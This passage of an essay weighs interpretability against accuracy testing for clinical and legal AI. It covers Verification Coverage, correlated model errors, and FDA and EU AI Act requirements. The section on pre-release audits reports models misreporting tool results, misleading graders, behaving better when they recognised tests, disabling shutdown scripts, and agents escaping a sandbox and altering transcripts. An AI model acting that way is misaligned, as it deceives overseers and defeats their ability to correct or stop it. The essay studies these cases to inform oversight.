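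Developers could still make part of the system readable. A language model could list the symptoms in a message, and a published scoring system could convert the list into an urgency level. A nurse could check the list against the message. The hour would not directly affect the score, though it could still influence which symptoms the model listed. Likewise, a legal model could identify trade-secret factors and leave lawyers to weigh them. Such systems would miss anything the list doesn't cover. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, vendors would at least have to measure how much accuracy is lost as a result.

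In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to design large models partly for inspection, with permanent logs that link each output to the internal circuits behind it. Certifiers and insurers could then use the logs as evidence. Sengupta et al. accept that these constraints can reduce a model's abilities, and that persuasive but untested explanations could give auditors false confidence. They also see large gaps between research demonstrations and systems ready for use, so a regulator could hardly demand such logs today.

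Rudin's example also shows why internal evidence isn't sufficient. Anyone can understand every step of the three-rule model, but a court in Wisconsin would still need local data to know whether the model predicts arrests there. The court would also have to decide whether the law allows the model to treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman. A complete trace of a language model would leave the same kinds of questions unanswered.

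### The case for relying on accuracy

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends the opposite position for medicine. London points to lithium as well as aspirin, since doctors prescribe it without a full explanation of its effects. In a passage quoted in *“Just” accuracy?*, London writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. *The Deception of Certainty* adds the other half of the argument, that some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out not to work. London concludes that careful trials are a better guide than theories about why something should work.

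*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument, because AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If a randomised trial found that the triage assistant got stroke patients to hospital sooner, a clinic that rejected it because it had no trace would harm patients for the sake of a theory. A trace is also a theory about why a system works, and medicine's record with such theories is a reason to be cautious about traces.

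The comparison with drugs is imperfect because trial evidence goes out of date faster for the triage assistant. Lithium is the same substance in every pharmacy and will be the same next year, but a vendor can change the assistant overnight, and its accuracy may depend on local habits, such as when people send messages. This is mainly a reason to repeat the tests, and traces go out of date too.

Other critics object to black-box systems even if they are accurate. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain their decisions give patients less effective and less respectful care. Chan would allow black-box systems only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. A nurse can check the messages that the clinic's assistant marks urgent, but would have to read all the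 others to confirm that they can wait, and the clinic bought the assistant to avoid that work.

*"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when a system allocates care. Triage allocates care, since moving one patient up the queue moves others down. A patient who waited too long could reasonably ask which criteria the clinic applied and whether it applied them to her. Published criteria and tests with altered messages could answer much of this. A trace would help if those tests left doubt about whether the assistant had used the criteria.

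The most sensible compromise may be to hold systems that act alone to a stricter standard. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds the arguments against autonomous black-box systems compelling but doesn't extend them to all unexplained medical AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* concerns systems that work alongside a clinician. According to the Hastings Center's summary, it argues that even approximate explanations can make the clinician and system more accurate together, though the experiments described earlier found mixed results.

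London's argument depends on counting outcomes, so it doesn't transfer well to law, where there are often no outcomes to count. The grounds for an answer therefore matter more in law, even though internal methods have been tested less there.

### Six requirements, and the weakest decides

Konrad and colleagues think the debate about looking inside AI systems has distracted people from deciding whether to use them. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that internal evidence should decide whether a system may be used. Instead, they propose a measure called Verification Coverage, which has six parts and applies to one system in one use.

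| Part | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much actual use falls within the approved purpose? | Share of logged queries within that purpose |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and proof that checkers can keep up with the model |
| Monitoring maturity | Will anyone notice failures and declining accuracy? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
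| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented process, with response times and results |
| Revocation readiness | When will use stop, and who will stop it? | Preset triggers, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act |

Each part scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest score:

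VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A triage assistant with everything except a monitoring plan would average 0.83, but its VC would be 0, so the clinic couldn't use it. The rule makes sense because the parts guard against different failures. An excellent appeals process won't help patients if the assistant's accuracy has fallen and nobody has noticed.

Konrad and colleagues' rule is also very strict. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62. Taken literally, the rule would have blocked the other 630. Some of those devices probably help patients, and withdrawing them would do harm too.

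The scores of 0 and 1 also depend heavily on the judgment of the person who awards them. An appeals process that rejects every appeal could score 1 if the clinic documents it well. No part of the measure assesses accuracy. Konrad and colleagues intend it to be used alongside test scores, and passing it only makes a system eligible for consideration, so a regulator would still need a minimum standard of accuracy, especially for the kinds of case where errors are most serious.

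In this scheme, internal evidence is one of four sources, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. Konrad and colleagues accept that it may be the most direct way to detect a model's hidden goals, and they call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. This is a broad concession, because it could cover any suspected cue that testers can't cleanly remove from a file.

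They also cite Basu and colleagues' 53-point gap between detecting hazards inside a model and acting on them as evidence that understanding a model doesn't give control over it. That figure is too high, as an earlier section explained. The point also has limited force here, because a clinic that detects a fault can refuse to use the assistant even if it can't correct the fault.

### A surgeon who works in every hospital

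Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of their results, the threat of a lawsuit and the power to take away their licences. Konrad and colleagues stress that they are comparing institutions, not minds. But those institutions work partly because of differences between surgeons that copies of a model lack.

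Suppose 500 clinics each receive one message describing a stroke in an unusual way. If a different nurse reads each message, and each nurse has an independent 10% chance of missing the stroke, they will miss about 50 strokes and almost certainly not all 500. If all the clinics instead use the same model, and there's a 10% chance that it has a blind spot for this description, the expected number of missed strokes is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 500.

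For cases in between, the standard deviation of the number missed is

√( n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where n is the number of clinics, p is the chance of a miss and ρ is the correlation between errors at any two clinics. With n = 500 and p = 0.1, it is about 7 if ρ is 0, 48 if ρ is 0.1, and 150 if ρ is 1. Nurses aren't entirely independent, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same protocols. A model's errors aren't identical everywhere either, because patients word their messages differently. Konrad and colleagues don't estimate the correlation for either group, but it is probably much higher for the model.

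Correlated errors also make second opinions less valuable. If a patient consults two independent nurses, the chance that both will miss her stroke is 1%. If she contacts two clinics that use the same model, the chance could be close to 10%.

A surgeon's abilities are also easier to infer from a few tests than a model's. Someone who performs one operation well can usually perform closely related ones, but a model may fail at a task that looks almost the same as one it does well. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get a similar-looking task right. They propose approving models only for specific uses, which is stricter than the usual practice for surgeons.

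A model's errors can be easier or harder to see than a surgeon's, depending on who keeps the records. Colleagues watch a surgeon work, and her bad results accumulate under her name. If a model misses one stroke at each of 500 clinics, each clinic may put its own case down to bad luck. If the clinics pool their records, however, investigators can rerun the model on every message, which they could never do with an operation. Konrad and colleagues assess each deployment separately, so all 500 could pass monitoring without anyone seeing the pattern. A regulator would also need to require clinics to share errors with each other.

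Withdrawing permission is harder too. A hospital that suspends a surgeon loses one surgeon, but a regulator that suspends the model takes the triage system away from 500 clinics at once. The regulator can credibly threaten to do this only if the clinics have enough staff to manage without the model.

These differences strengthen the case for internal evidence in one respect. An internal examination of a model applies to every clinic that uses the same version in the same way, whereas even a perfect understanding of one surgeon's brain would reveal little about another's. An examination that would be unreasonable for a single clinic could therefore be reasonable for a vendor with hundreds of them. If 500 clinics use the model, for example, a 1,000-hour examination amounts to two hours per clinic.

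### What US regulators ask for

Under a 2016 US law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Konrad and colleagues cite the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support as applying this test.

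The test concerns the medical basis of a recommendation, not the computation behind it. Suppose the triage assistant displays "chest pain and sweating" and the relevant guideline next to a message it marks urgent. A nurse can check both, so the display may well pass even if the assistant was responding to the time of day. Internal evidence could show whether the displayed reasons led to the recommendation, but the test doesn't require this evidence.

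The triage assistant might fail the test for a different reason. A nurse can review the messages at the top of the queue, but by the time she reads the others, the assistant's ranking has already delayed them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, because people under time pressure tend to rely on a machine's suggestions. A tool meant to spot emergencies would therefore probably count as a device.

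The maker of a device has to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective or, in most cases, that it is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. For AI devices, this evidence comes mainly from testing the output. A maker can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including the tests that each new version must pass. Such a plan would be a natural place for repeated checks of the model's internals, for instance to see whether a retrained assistant still detects drug conflicts, but makers don't have to include them.

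No US agency plays the FDA's role for legal software. A law firm can start using the trade-secret assistant without anyone's approval, though its lawyers remain responsible for what they file.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices as well as triage and court systems. The main duties were postponed and now take effect on 2 December 2027 for triage and court systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The table shows where internal evidence could help meet these duties.

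| Duty | Does it call for internal evidence? | Where internal evidence could help |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | No | Suggesting hidden cues to test |
| Use relevant and representative data | No | Very little, since examining the data is more direct |
| Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness | No | Finding inputs that make the system fail |
| Document the system's general logic and main design choices | It calls for a description, but not a trace | Checking that the description is true |
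| Allow people to interpret and oversee the system | The Act mentions interpretation tools as an example | Showing overseers what influenced an answer |
| Keep logs and monitor the system in use | It calls for logs of events, but not of activations | Raising an alarm when an answer conflicts with a probe |

The Act's duty on oversight offers the clearest opening for using internal evidence. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must stay aware of automation bias. A readout of the system's internals could help them interpret the output if it has been tested, but could make automation bias worse if it hasn't. The Act doesn't set a standard of faithfulness for such tools, so an organisation could easily buy one that looks convincing but misrepresents how the system works.

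The Act also lets some outside certifiers ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary to assess the system and all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This is close to what Casper and colleagues want, and it can apply to medical devices that need outside certification. For court systems, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself. The right of access therefore covers medicine, where outcomes can often show whether a system works, but is mostly missing in law, where outcomes often can't show this.

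### What developers look for before release

The companies that build the largest models already use internal evidence when they decide whether to release them. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 combined automated behaviour tests with attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose. In the case of the rigged calculator, the behaviour tests first revealed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's result. The descriptions of the model's activations then suggested why. They mentioned deception only at the word where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

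In a more troubling case from a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to descriptions of its internal activity, it was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade its work, but nothing it wrote mentioned this.

Internal methods can also make a test informative again when a model has learned to recognise it. Anthropic's standard tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers steered it away from the idea that it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The same method might show whether a triage assistant is more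 careful with a hospital's test messages than with real ones. Testers would again need random steering of the same strength as a control.

Even so, neither of the two best-known interpretability teams treats these methods as proof of safety. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on practical problems where they could measure progress. They thought a near-complete account of a model was still far out of reach. They had also expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

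They now recommend trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had shifted from fully explaining models to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. This work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internals, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

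An internal audit that finds no fault deserves even less weight than one that finds a fault. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". By the same principle, a regulator could reasonably let a confirmed internal fault block a system, but give only modest credit for an audit that finds nothing.

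Developers don't always have internal evidence when they need it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. The investigators found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A hospital investigating a missed stroke could face a similar problem if it had kept the assistant's written explanations but not the exact version of the model.

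All of these audits look for misconduct, such as deception, sabotage or cheating on tests. They don't establish that a model ranks strokes above sore throats or applies the burden of proof correctly. An honest model can still give low priority to a stroke because it learned a bad pattern from old records. Audits for misconduct and audits for errors of judgment sometimes overlap. The early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian was inferring people's native language from weak cues, and a triage assistant could misjudge patients in much the same way. But a hospital can't assume that a developer's general audit looked for such errors in medical messages, so it would have to ask the vendor to test for them, using the hospital's own kinds of patient and definition of an emergency.
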